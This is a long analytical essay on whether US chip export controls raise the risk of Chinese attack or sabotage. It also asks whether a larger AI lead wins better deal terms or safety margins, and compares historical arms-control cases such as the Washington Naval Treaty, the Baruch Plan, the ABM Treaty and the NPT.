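A stronger reason to doubt that China would gain much is that American companies would keep the chips they already had. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would need 18 years at its current rate of production to match the computing power that the main US cloud companies alone hold. At the 2030 rate in Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, that would fall to about a year. By then, however, American factories should have begun to make Taiwan less important. So in the years when a cutoff would hurt the United States most, China would be least able to use the time it gained.

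Restrictions on chips therefore reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, while restrictions on chipmaking machines reduce what it could gain. Without those machines, China can't produce enough chips to take advantage of an American shortage.

Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are also mainly political. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect political considerations to matter most in any decision. The dates they watch have little to do with chips. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the party holds its next congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and the military's corruption scandals and limited combat experience. Fear of losing the AI race is more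 likely to tip a close decision than to cause an invasion by itself.

### Would an American lead threaten China's survival?

Fearon, the theorist of commitment problems, argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that advanced AI would not let the United States overpower a nuclear-armed country, contrary to the assumption behind the most frightening scenarios. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its opponent's weapons in a surprise strike or build a nearly perfect defense.

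Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a missile shield possible. A disarming strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make this harder with decoys, unpredictable movements and command systems disconnected from outside networks. A missile shield would face even worse problems, and an opponent could look for ways to deliver a bomb without missiles. Rodriguez's interview reaches a similar conclusion about disarming strikes, though it identifies the digital networks between leaders and their weapons as perhaps the most plausible weak point.

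North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons can give. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. Despite its huge advantages, the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons program. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which depended on size and strength. He compares intense conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the issue.

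If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon, they won't see the chip controls as a threat to their country's survival. China could still lose wealth, influence and smaller conflicts because of the controls, but a government would be very unlikely to risk nuclear war to avoid those losses. In the bargaining model, the expected shift in power would be fairly small, while the damage from war would remain enormous.

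Fearon accepts, however, that AI could help a country take or defend territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon make an invasion of Taiwan hopeless, they could have a reason to act early even if their nuclear force were perfectly secure.

Fearon also expects a state that worries about its deterrent to build more weapons or hide them better. That would be expensive and carry its own dangers, but it would be much safer for China than attacking American data centers.

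### What Chinese leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about AI, Chinese leaders may disagree with him. Mueller argues that deterrence depends more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on how fast it is really approaching. Fear of a decisive American advantage could lead to an attack even if that fear were mistaken. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate.

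RAND's exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI offer some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. The participants were advising Washington, but Chinese officials with the same belief could easily reason the same way.

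There is little sign that Chinese leaders believe this. Mazarr cites broad agreement among reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and view the competition as gradual. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* finds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest that Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is overblown, though they caution that China's political system makes its leaders' views hard to judge. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote in August 2025, so Beijing's view may have changed.

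Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt three separate things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, they would put the overall danger at 12.5 percent. If strict controls raised the last two estimates to 70 percent each, their estimate of the danger would almost double, to about 25 percent.

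The result is very different if Chinese leaders consider a decisive advantage nearly impossible. If they put the chance of one at 2 percent, the same controls would raise the overall danger from 0.5 percent to about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the effect of the controls depends on how powerful Chinese leaders expect AI to become.

American behavior can influence that expectation too. A government that gives up billions of dollars in chip sales to protect a lead presumably thinks the lead is valuable. Public statements may also matter. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival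 is insecure. He admits that the US government has fairly little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that want to attract investment.

### Cheaper ways to respond

China could also let the United States go first. Mueller suggests it might follow closely behind, exploit American breakthroughs and try to put them to better use. Under this plan, China would prioritize espionage, while sabotage could be counterproductive because it would delay the work China hoped to copy. Chinese companies already distill American models, which fits this approach. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control AGI developed by a private company.

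The controls could make waiting and copying the best models less attractive to China, because it would gain less from models it lacked the chips to run widely. The current chip shortage probably has some of this effect already. Still, China can also build up its own chip industry or put economic pressure on the United States, and both are much less dangerous than an attack.

Some of China's easier responses to the controls are hostile. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because they would so clearly do great harm. Small attacks are harder to deter, especially if the attacker expects to stay hidden. The victim may not be able to show who was responsible, and nobody would believe a threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear weapons. Attacks that are easy to conceal also tend to achieve less. So if China did respond with hostile action, limited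 and deniable sabotage would be much more likely than an open strike. The greater danger would come afterwards, if the United States discovered the sabotage and retaliated.

### What the controls add

Most of these dangers would exist without export controls. American companies would still earn far more from AI than Chinese ones and could probably afford more chips. American executives would still talk about military superiority, and Taiwan would still be in dispute. If superintelligence threatened China's survival, it would do so even if Nvidia could sell its chips in China.

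How much the controls add to the risk of attack or sabotage depends first on how much they change the race. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, think the controls are too weak to stop the two countries from reaching rough technological parity. They expect any temporary lead to be so uncertain in size and duration that it would discourage dramatic action. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, considers uncertainty about a rival's abilities the main source of danger, because it makes miscalculation more likely. Both views can be right, since a state that is unsure whether it is losing has a reason to wait but may also be too quick to believe an alarming report.

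Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, so the controls have probably not yet given Beijing much reason to fear a sudden defeat. They add to the risk of attack or sabotage most clearly by giving Beijing evidence of Washington's intentions, because they are a deliberate act by the US government. A gap that came from American companies' greater wealth would be little evidence of those intentions. The controls also reduce what China would lose from a conflict that interrupted the chip trade.

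These effects would matter much more if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was near and decisive. They might then see a new restriction as an attempt to shut China out in the final stage of the race, even if the same rule would only have irritated them a few years earlier. The risk from the controls therefore depends partly on when Washington tightens them.

Lifting the controls would not necessarily undo the harm. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that people tend to notice what fits their suspicions, so American restraint might not reassure Beijing much. Lifting the controls could also let China catch up faster and give American leaders a reason of their own to consider an attack.

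The United States can reduce the danger of sabotage without deciding whether to keep the controls. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Backup data centers and better ways to identify an attacker would make sabotage less rewarding without threatening China. But duplicate facilities cost money and can slow development, and Mueller expects private companies to resist those sacrifices unless somebody convinces them of the need.

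## Does a larger lead win the leader better terms?

A side that expects to do badly without a deal will usually accept worse terms, and the case for prolonging the American lead starts from that premise. Supporters of the controls often add a separate claim, that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down and make its AI safe. A lead could help with bargaining but not safety, or the reverse.

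### What a weaker rival will accept

Suppose two countries divide benefits worth 1 in each period, and each would lose 0.05 per period from fighting, whoever wins. A rival with a 0.40 chance of winning can expect 0.35 from fighting (0.40 − 0.05), so it will accept any share above that. If export controls cut its chance to 0.25, it will accept any share above 0.20.

| Rival's chance of winning | Least the rival accepts | Most the leader gives | Rival's share if they split the difference |
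|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The longer lead is worth an extra 0.15 per period to the leader. But the bargaining range is 0.10 wide in both rows, because its width depends only on what the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, a longer lead gets the leader better terms without making a deal more likely.

The example assumes above all that the leader will keep its word, so a rival that settles for a quarter of the benefits gets that share in every later period. It also assumes that both sides agree on the rival's chances, that they can divide the benefits in any proportion, and that the balance of power has stopped changing. If it is still changing, the rival may have a motive for preventive action instead. The alternative to an AI agreement is usually more racing, not war, but the arithmetic still works if 0.25 is China's chance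 of winning the race and 0.05 is what each country would save by not racing.

Fearon's chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection suggests that a lead in AI would not greatly reduce what China can expect without a deal, since a nuclear-armed country can resist demands from a much stronger one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is less confident that nuclear weapons would provide this protection. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he warns that powerful AI might find ways to strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a country might not dare to answer a swarm of drones with nuclear weapons. He offers these as possibilities rather than forecasts. Weakening China's deterrent in these ways would make it settle for less, but would also give it more to fear.

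### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei has argued for the controls more persistently than almost anyone in the industry. His company competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the controls. In 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies deny chips to authoritarian countries and use AI to achieve military superiority. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his proposal that the coalition also offer the benefits of AI to "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported its strategy to promote democracy.

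In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. He wanted to deny China military dominance but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

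Amodei doubted that smugglers could move a million chips, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that they had come close to that by the end of 2025 and may have passed it. Chinese models were still within about a year of American ones in late 2026. The controls have not yet produced the world Amodei hoped for, in which there is a single AI power.

Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also described how the coalition would grow. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other, deny them to adversaries, defend each other and coordinate their rules for dangerous models. As the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside increased, countries with less in common with the founders would also want to join, and ideally the whole world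 would. This would make a deal more valuable to a country outside the coalition and leave it worse off if it refused.

But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which to China's rulers is a very different demand from accepting a smaller share of the benefits. A cap on training runs would take away some of their power abroad, but a ban on AI surveillance could weaken their hold on power at home, and they might refuse it whatever they were offered in return. The assumption that the two sides can divide everything in any proportion probably fails here. Amodei has also called for democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is hard to reconcile with promising to leave a treaty partner alone.

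Amodei does not expect China to agree to slow down in any case. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that he cannot see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given that the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce a promise. He therefore firmly supports the controls but only partly sides with people who want them to lead to an agreement with Beijing. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests.

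### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an agreement that China would find easier to join. The name comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to international rules for sharing peaceful nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons.

Under O'Keefe's proposed agreement, members would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries, to compensate members for the burden of regulation. They would also use export controls and security rules to keep nonmembers from building dangerous systems and undercutting that regulation. An international body would set the standards, members would write them into national law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to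 advanced chips and AI models. That threat is strong because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

O'Keefe points out that a country that receives chips and model weights as a reward could leave the agreement and keep them. Members could instead offer subsidized access, which they can cut off, to models that run in their own data centers. But a reward that the giver can stop at any time is worth less to a country that doubts the giver's intentions, as China would.

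He leaves open whether only democracies should be members. He warns that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. That has not happened yet, and exclusion still does China a lot of harm. But the harm will shrink as Chinese factories improve, so a leader that hopes to trade chips for restraint has a reason to offer them early.

### Spending a lead on safety

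A lead might also make AI safer without any agreement. Amodei argues that denying chips to authoritarian countries gives democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months since 2023. With that lead, the United States could spend three months on extra testing and still be four months ahead. With an 18-month lead, it could spend a year on testing and still be six months ahead. Amodei limits the claim to a few years because he expects China to build its own chips after that.

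However, America's lead over China can be longer than the top American company's lead over its domestic rivals. If the best American developer is two months ahead of the next one, a six-month pause would lose it first place to another American company, however far behind China is. Amodei accepts this, and wants common legal rules to govern the race among companies in democracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block their release. Without rules like these, the controls could lengthen the national lead, but American companies would still have little reason to use it for safety. In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners.

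Delay may also have a downside. Sarah Kreps, who sees uncertainty as the main danger, suggests in the same collection that a faster and more open race could be more stable. If she is right, a leader that uses its lead to move cautiously also prolongs the uncertainty. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, since it leaves too little time to prevent accidents and misuse.

### Does a wider gap make a race safer?

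In mathematical models of this kind of race, the effect of a wider gap depends mostly on how much the side that is behind can gain by taking risks.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a foundational model in 2016. According to *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), it examines how ability, uncertainty and enmity between the teams affect the precautions they take, and therefore the risk of disaster.

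A simpler model of a race, with similar features, shows why a gap can help. Two teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that their AI causes no disaster if they win. Each unit of safety uses up one unit of ability, and the team with more ability left over wins. The leader starts with Δ more ability than the other team. A disaster is worth 0 to both teams, winning safely is worth 1, and a safe win by the other team is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

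If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e). The laggard therefore prefers to cut corners if s × e is greater than Δ. The most careful the leader can be without tempting it is

**s = Δ / e**

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 reduces that to 20 percent, and a lead of 0.5 removes the risk. So a wider gap lets the leader be more careful and gives the laggard less reason to cut corners, which is consistent with the safety argument. But halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. If the measures that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, the race would be as dangerous as before.

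This race model assumes that both teams know who is ahead and that the faster one always wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a less advanced technology can win if its owner deploys it early and gets lucky. The paper models two states that gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. For each state, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

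Stafford and colleagues then compare a race that has a clear leader with one in which the laggard has caught up. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, the answer depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's weaker technology works:

- If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe, and a gap makes no difference.
- If it is moderate, the laggard holds back while it is behind, but both states take some risks once it catches up. A gap is then safer than a tie.
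- If it is high, the laggard gambles while it is behind because it has little other hope of winning. It would deploy more carefully if it caught up, so the gap is more dangerous than a tie.

The leader may also take more risks when it faces a reckless laggard, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up, which makes the race safer again, so a medium-sized gap is the most dangerous. China's models are only months behind, so it looks more like a capable but frustrated laggard than a hopeless one. Whether it would gamble depends on how bad its leaders think an American victory would be, and so far they have shown little sign of desperation.

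In the model, using a lead for safety research can backfire. Making a powerful technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because a state that would have waited may now deploy it. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Just above 17 percent, the laggard waits, so an improvement that brings the risk slightly below that level makes the whole race more dangerous. Large improvements still help, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that making weaker versions safer may sometimes do more good.

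Stafford and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that each side's chance of finishing is unaffected by how far ahead the other is. If a laggard could drop out, they would expect the most corner-cutting when it was close to giving up. Controls strong enough to make China abandon the race would presumably have to take it through that point. They warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow gaps, and think that reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, may work better.

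Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, leave out gaps altogether. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than one-half. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

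**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. With a shared loss of 1, both countries race even though both would be better off if neither did. With a shared loss of 3, each prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

A gap would change this through the term 0.5 − x, which is the amount by which acceleration improves a country's chance of coming first. If one country were so far ahead that acceleration added only five percentage points to either side's chance, the gain would fall to 0.4, and a shared cost of 1 would be enough to make restraint attractive. If the laggard could add 35 points by accelerating, its gain would be 2.8. A wide gap therefore makes restraint more attractive when neither side can do much to change the result, but a gap that the laggard could close with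 a reckless effort may be worse than no gap.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI might arrive in any period and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is then easier to sustain if it brings higher returns than accelerating alone. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, the extra return has to be at least 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, and at least 1 if the chance is 50 percent. A leader therefore has a better chance of using its lead to negotiate while AGI still seems far off.

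Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's basic game, cooperation would bring the most growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes matters worse, as do preemptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons". Abraham and colleagues, however, find that repetition can support cooperation if the countries value the future enough and can detect cheating. In both studies, a large enough shared danger could make cooperation worthwhile.

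### Why a strong leader may not get a deal

The shared danger creates a tension between using a lead to work more carefully and using it to get a deal. Suppose the rival has a 0.25 chance of winning, and racing also carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that destroys all the benefits. Without a deal, the rival can expect 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.175, and the leader 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.05, or 0.625. The rival's share in a deal could be anything from 0.175 to 0.375. If a longer lead lets the leader work carefully enough to cut the risk to 2 percent, the range shrinks to between 0.195 and 0.315. If inspections and slower progress would reduce the two countries' combined benefits by 0.15, a deal is worth making in the first case but not in the second.

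The better a lead works as a safety margin, the less the leader needs an agreement. This matters even if the danger has fallen, because Amodei, who supports the controls, estimates that the lead will last only a few years, and the agreement was supposed to keep protecting both sides after that. The leader may also hope to make its advantage permanent, in which case waiting will look better than signing.

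The rival also has reason to hesitate, because it fears that the leader will break its promise once the gap has grown. Suppose the leader offers a share of 0.30, the most it would give to a rival with a 0.25 chance of winning. By the time the leader broke its promise, the rival's chance of winning would be 0.10, and it could get only 0.05 by fighting. It will therefore accept the offer only if it thinks the leader is more than 60 percent likely to keep its word. A growing lead makes the rival willing to take less, but it also makes a broken promise more damaging. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members of an agreement from acting alone. China would probably need some such limit on the United States, and American negotiators might well resist it.

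Harsh terms may not last, either. A rival that signs for 0.25 while its chance of winning is 0.25 has little reason to cheat. If its chip industry then matures and its chance rises to 0.40, it could get 0.35 by fighting, so it will want to renegotiate or break the treaty. No fixed share works in both periods, because the leader will give at most 0.30 at first and the rival will later want at least 0.35. The two sides could instead agree on a share that starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.40 as the rival catches up. The leader would get better terms while its lead lasted, but would have to accept from the start that they were temporary.

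## Have weaker states accepted agreements that kept them in second place?

Japan accepted such an agreement in 1922, when it agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of America's. Most countries have since promised never to build the nuclear weapons that five others already had. But the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy while only the United States had the bomb, and it accepted limits on its missiles only once it had nearly caught up. China has so far declined to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal, which is much smaller than the American one.

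| | Size of the gap | Where the gap was heading | What the weaker side would get | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan could have 60 percent of US battleship tonnage | Wider, if the US built all it had planned | A capped US fleet and no new US bases near Japan | Until the end of 1936, when Japan left |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nine US atomic bombs, no Soviet ones | More US bombs, but a Soviet program under way | A promise that the US would give up its bombs later | The Soviet Union refused it |
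| US-Soviet missile limits, 1972 | Rough parity in missiles, a US lead in technology | The Soviet Union had nearly caught up | Equal limits on missile defenses | The defense treaty held until the US left in 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear powers, no bombs elsewhere | Narrower for the few states able to build a bomb | Civilian nuclear technology and the same promise from neighbors | Still in force, though India never joined and North Korea left |

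### Battleships, 1922

The Washington treaty stopped a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the most powerful weapons of their day. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference of naval powers by naming the ships he wanted each of them to scrap. He also proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan build no new capital ships for ten years and keep their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes this ratio as an "anchor" for the hard bargaining that followed. The final text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed 525,000 tons each to the United States and Britain and 315,000 to Japan.

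Japanese naval doctrine called for a fleet 70 percent the size of America's, the smallest that officers thought would let them win a war. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent. According to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023), he thought that if Japan tried to compete, it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it." Japan accepted second place in the treaty because it expected to fall further behind without one. Its economy was so much smaller than America's that an unlimited race would probably have left it with much less than 60 percent of the American fleet.

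As a further concession to Japan, the United States promised to build no new bases or fortifications on most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Britain and Japan accepted similar limits on some of their own islands. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would therefore have been very far from a well-equipped base. The historian John D. Maurer concludes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that this gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. Japan would be weaker than the United States overall but probably stronger close to home, where it expected to fight.

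Maurer and his coauthor, John H. Maurer of the US Naval War College, use the case to argue for negotiating from strength. President Harding told a friendly journalist before the conference that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would race them. Katō and his British counterparts believed the United States would win that race. Maurer and Maurer conclude that major breakthroughs in arms control have depended on rivals' fear of American power, and they recommend building up American forces, including in AI, as the best route to future agreements.

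Their own account also supports another explanation, which is that all three governments were looking for a way to cut military spending. Congress did not want to pay for Harding's naval race, and a resolution by Senator William Borah had forced him to call the conference. The British economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921. Japan's prime minister told its parliament that the treaty would let Japan cut military spending and keep a little money for the future. It is therefore hard to tell how much Harding's threat added.

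Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The note its ambassador delivered, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for the "discontinuance of the ratio system". According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the ambassador said Japan would discard half its navy if all three powers accepted a common upper limit. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that America stood for equality of security rather than equality of armaments.

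Japan evidently minded the inequality itself, since it offered to scrap half its fleet in return for an equal limit. But equal fleets would also have suited Japan militarily, because the United States had two oceans to guard, so the offer does not show whether pride or strategy mattered more. John H. Maurer writes in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that the treaty had given Japan important strategic benefits. Japan's naval leaders did not see it that way and wanted to build more ships.

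Japan's naval leaders had also stopped believing that the United States would outbuild them. The country turned inward during the Depression, and Maurer and Maurer report that these leaders decided its economic potential mattered little if its politicians would not pay for ships. When Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, American and British leaders were calm because they expected to win any race that followed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, while Japan's admirals were betting that no race would follow. Roosevelt at first held down American construction to tempt Japan back, which seemed to prove the admirals right. By the time he ordered an enormous fleet, Japan had a temporary head start, and its leaders used it to attack in 1941 instead of returning to the ratio.

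### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. It would send inspectors everywhere, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

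The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying atomic weapons before working out the controls. The order mattered because whoever moved first would be exposed if the other side stopped halfway. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have given up their weapons work while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Even after dismantling them, the United States would have known how to build more. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by the end of that year the United States had about 170.

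This counts against the argument from strength. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, a far bigger lead than it had in battleships in 1922, and got nothing for it. Spaniel (2015) offers an explanation in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*. He argues that a state's choice between suspending a weapons program in exchange for compensation and building the weapons anyway depends on whether the stronger side can credibly threaten a preventive war, and especially on whether that will change.

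An invented example shows how the argument works. The stakes are the same as in the earlier bargaining examples, worth 1 in this period and 9 in all later periods combined. The weaker country can get 0.2 per period without a bomb and 0.5 per period with one. Building a bomb costs it 1 and takes one period.

Suppose first that the stronger country will never be willing to attack. If the weaker country builds now, it gets 0.2 in this period and 4.5 later, minus the cost of 1, for a total of 3.7. The stronger country can match that by giving it 0.37 in every period. Both gain from this deal because neither pays for a bomb, and the stronger country keeps paying because the weaker one could start building if the payments stopped.

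Now suppose that the stronger country is too tired of war to attack in this period but will be ready to from the next one onwards. From then on, the weaker country can no longer threaten to build, because an attack would stop it, and the stronger country has no reason to give it more than 0.2 a period. The weaker country knows this today. Even if it got everything in this period, its total would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Building now is still worth 3.7, so it builds, although both countries would have been better off with a permanent deal that gave it between 0.37 and 0.47 a period.

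Spaniel (2019) applies the model to the Soviet decision. After the Second World War the United States was in no condition to fight the Soviet Union over its bomb program, but Moscow had reason to worry that this would not last, so it pursued the bomb while it could. A bigger American lead would not have helped, because any American promise of compensation would have been worth little once the United States was able to fight again.

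Simpler explanations also fit the Soviet case, and Stalin might well have refused any terms. He had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and a secretive dictatorship had plenty of reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its mines and laboratories.

Still, the model implies a possible problem with export controls, which obstruct a rival's program without a war. If Chinese leaders think the United States cannot stop their chip industry now but may be able to later, through tighter rules or more cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, they should build as fast as they can and regard any offer of chips as temporary. If they think the United States will never be able to stop them, they can safely accept a deal, since they could always go back to building. A leading state whose power to cut off its rival is growing may therefore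 find it harder to get the rival to accept its offers.

### Missiles and missile defenses, 1972

In the mid-1960s the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. President Johnson proposed limits on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, and the Soviet government at first refused. It agreed to talks in 1968, when its missile force was growing fast. By the time the two sides signed agreements in May 1972, the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

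One of the two agreements signed by the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with about 1,050. The United States kept its leads in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, which the freeze did not cover. Although it was the richest and most powerful country in the world, it disliked accepting the smaller number, as Japan had, and the US Senate demanded equal limits in any later treaty.

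The other agreement, the ABM Treaty, is the closer parallel to AI, because it limited a technology in which the United States was clearly ahead. John D. Maurer describes how American officials tried to use that lead to get better terms. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce defenses far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. In 1971 the Defense Department began insisting on four American ABM bases for every Soviet one. After most of a year of negotiation, the American negotiators had lowered their demand to two for one, while the Soviet side held out for equal numbers. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed each country two bases.

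Congress had weakened the American position. The first phase of the US defense system survived in the Senate in 1969 only because the vice president broke a 50-50 tie, so Soviet negotiators could doubt that the United States would build what it threatened to. Harding had the same difficulty in 1921. Any president who threatened to outspend China on AI would depend on private companies as well as Congress to carry out the threat.

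Laird and Packard did get some of what they wanted in the treaty's details. It allowed research on new kinds of defenses, permitted some testing even though this made cheating harder to detect, and let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Those who wanted an American advantage saw the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet deployments until the politics at home improved. This formally equal treaty ended in 2002, when the United States, the stronger side, no longer wanted it and used the withdrawal clause. The unequal treaty of 1922 had ended because the weaker side no longer wanted it.

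Better surveillance could also explain why the Soviet Union limited its arsenal only at parity. By the late 1960s, it and the United States both had satellites that could count missile silos, so neither had to admit inspectors, as Stalin would have had to in 1946. The Soviet Union had also signed a treaty in 1963, when it was still well behind, that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That treaty applied the same rule to everyone and did not limit the size of any country's arsenal, which probably made it easier to accept.

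Later agreements also set equal limits, even when one side had to cut more to meet them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set the limit at zero for both sides, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States to reach it. The Soviet government was willing to make the larger cut, though it would not sign an agreement that gave it a lower limit.

### A treaty that most weaker states joined

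The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is openly unequal. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear plants. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 countries have joined, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

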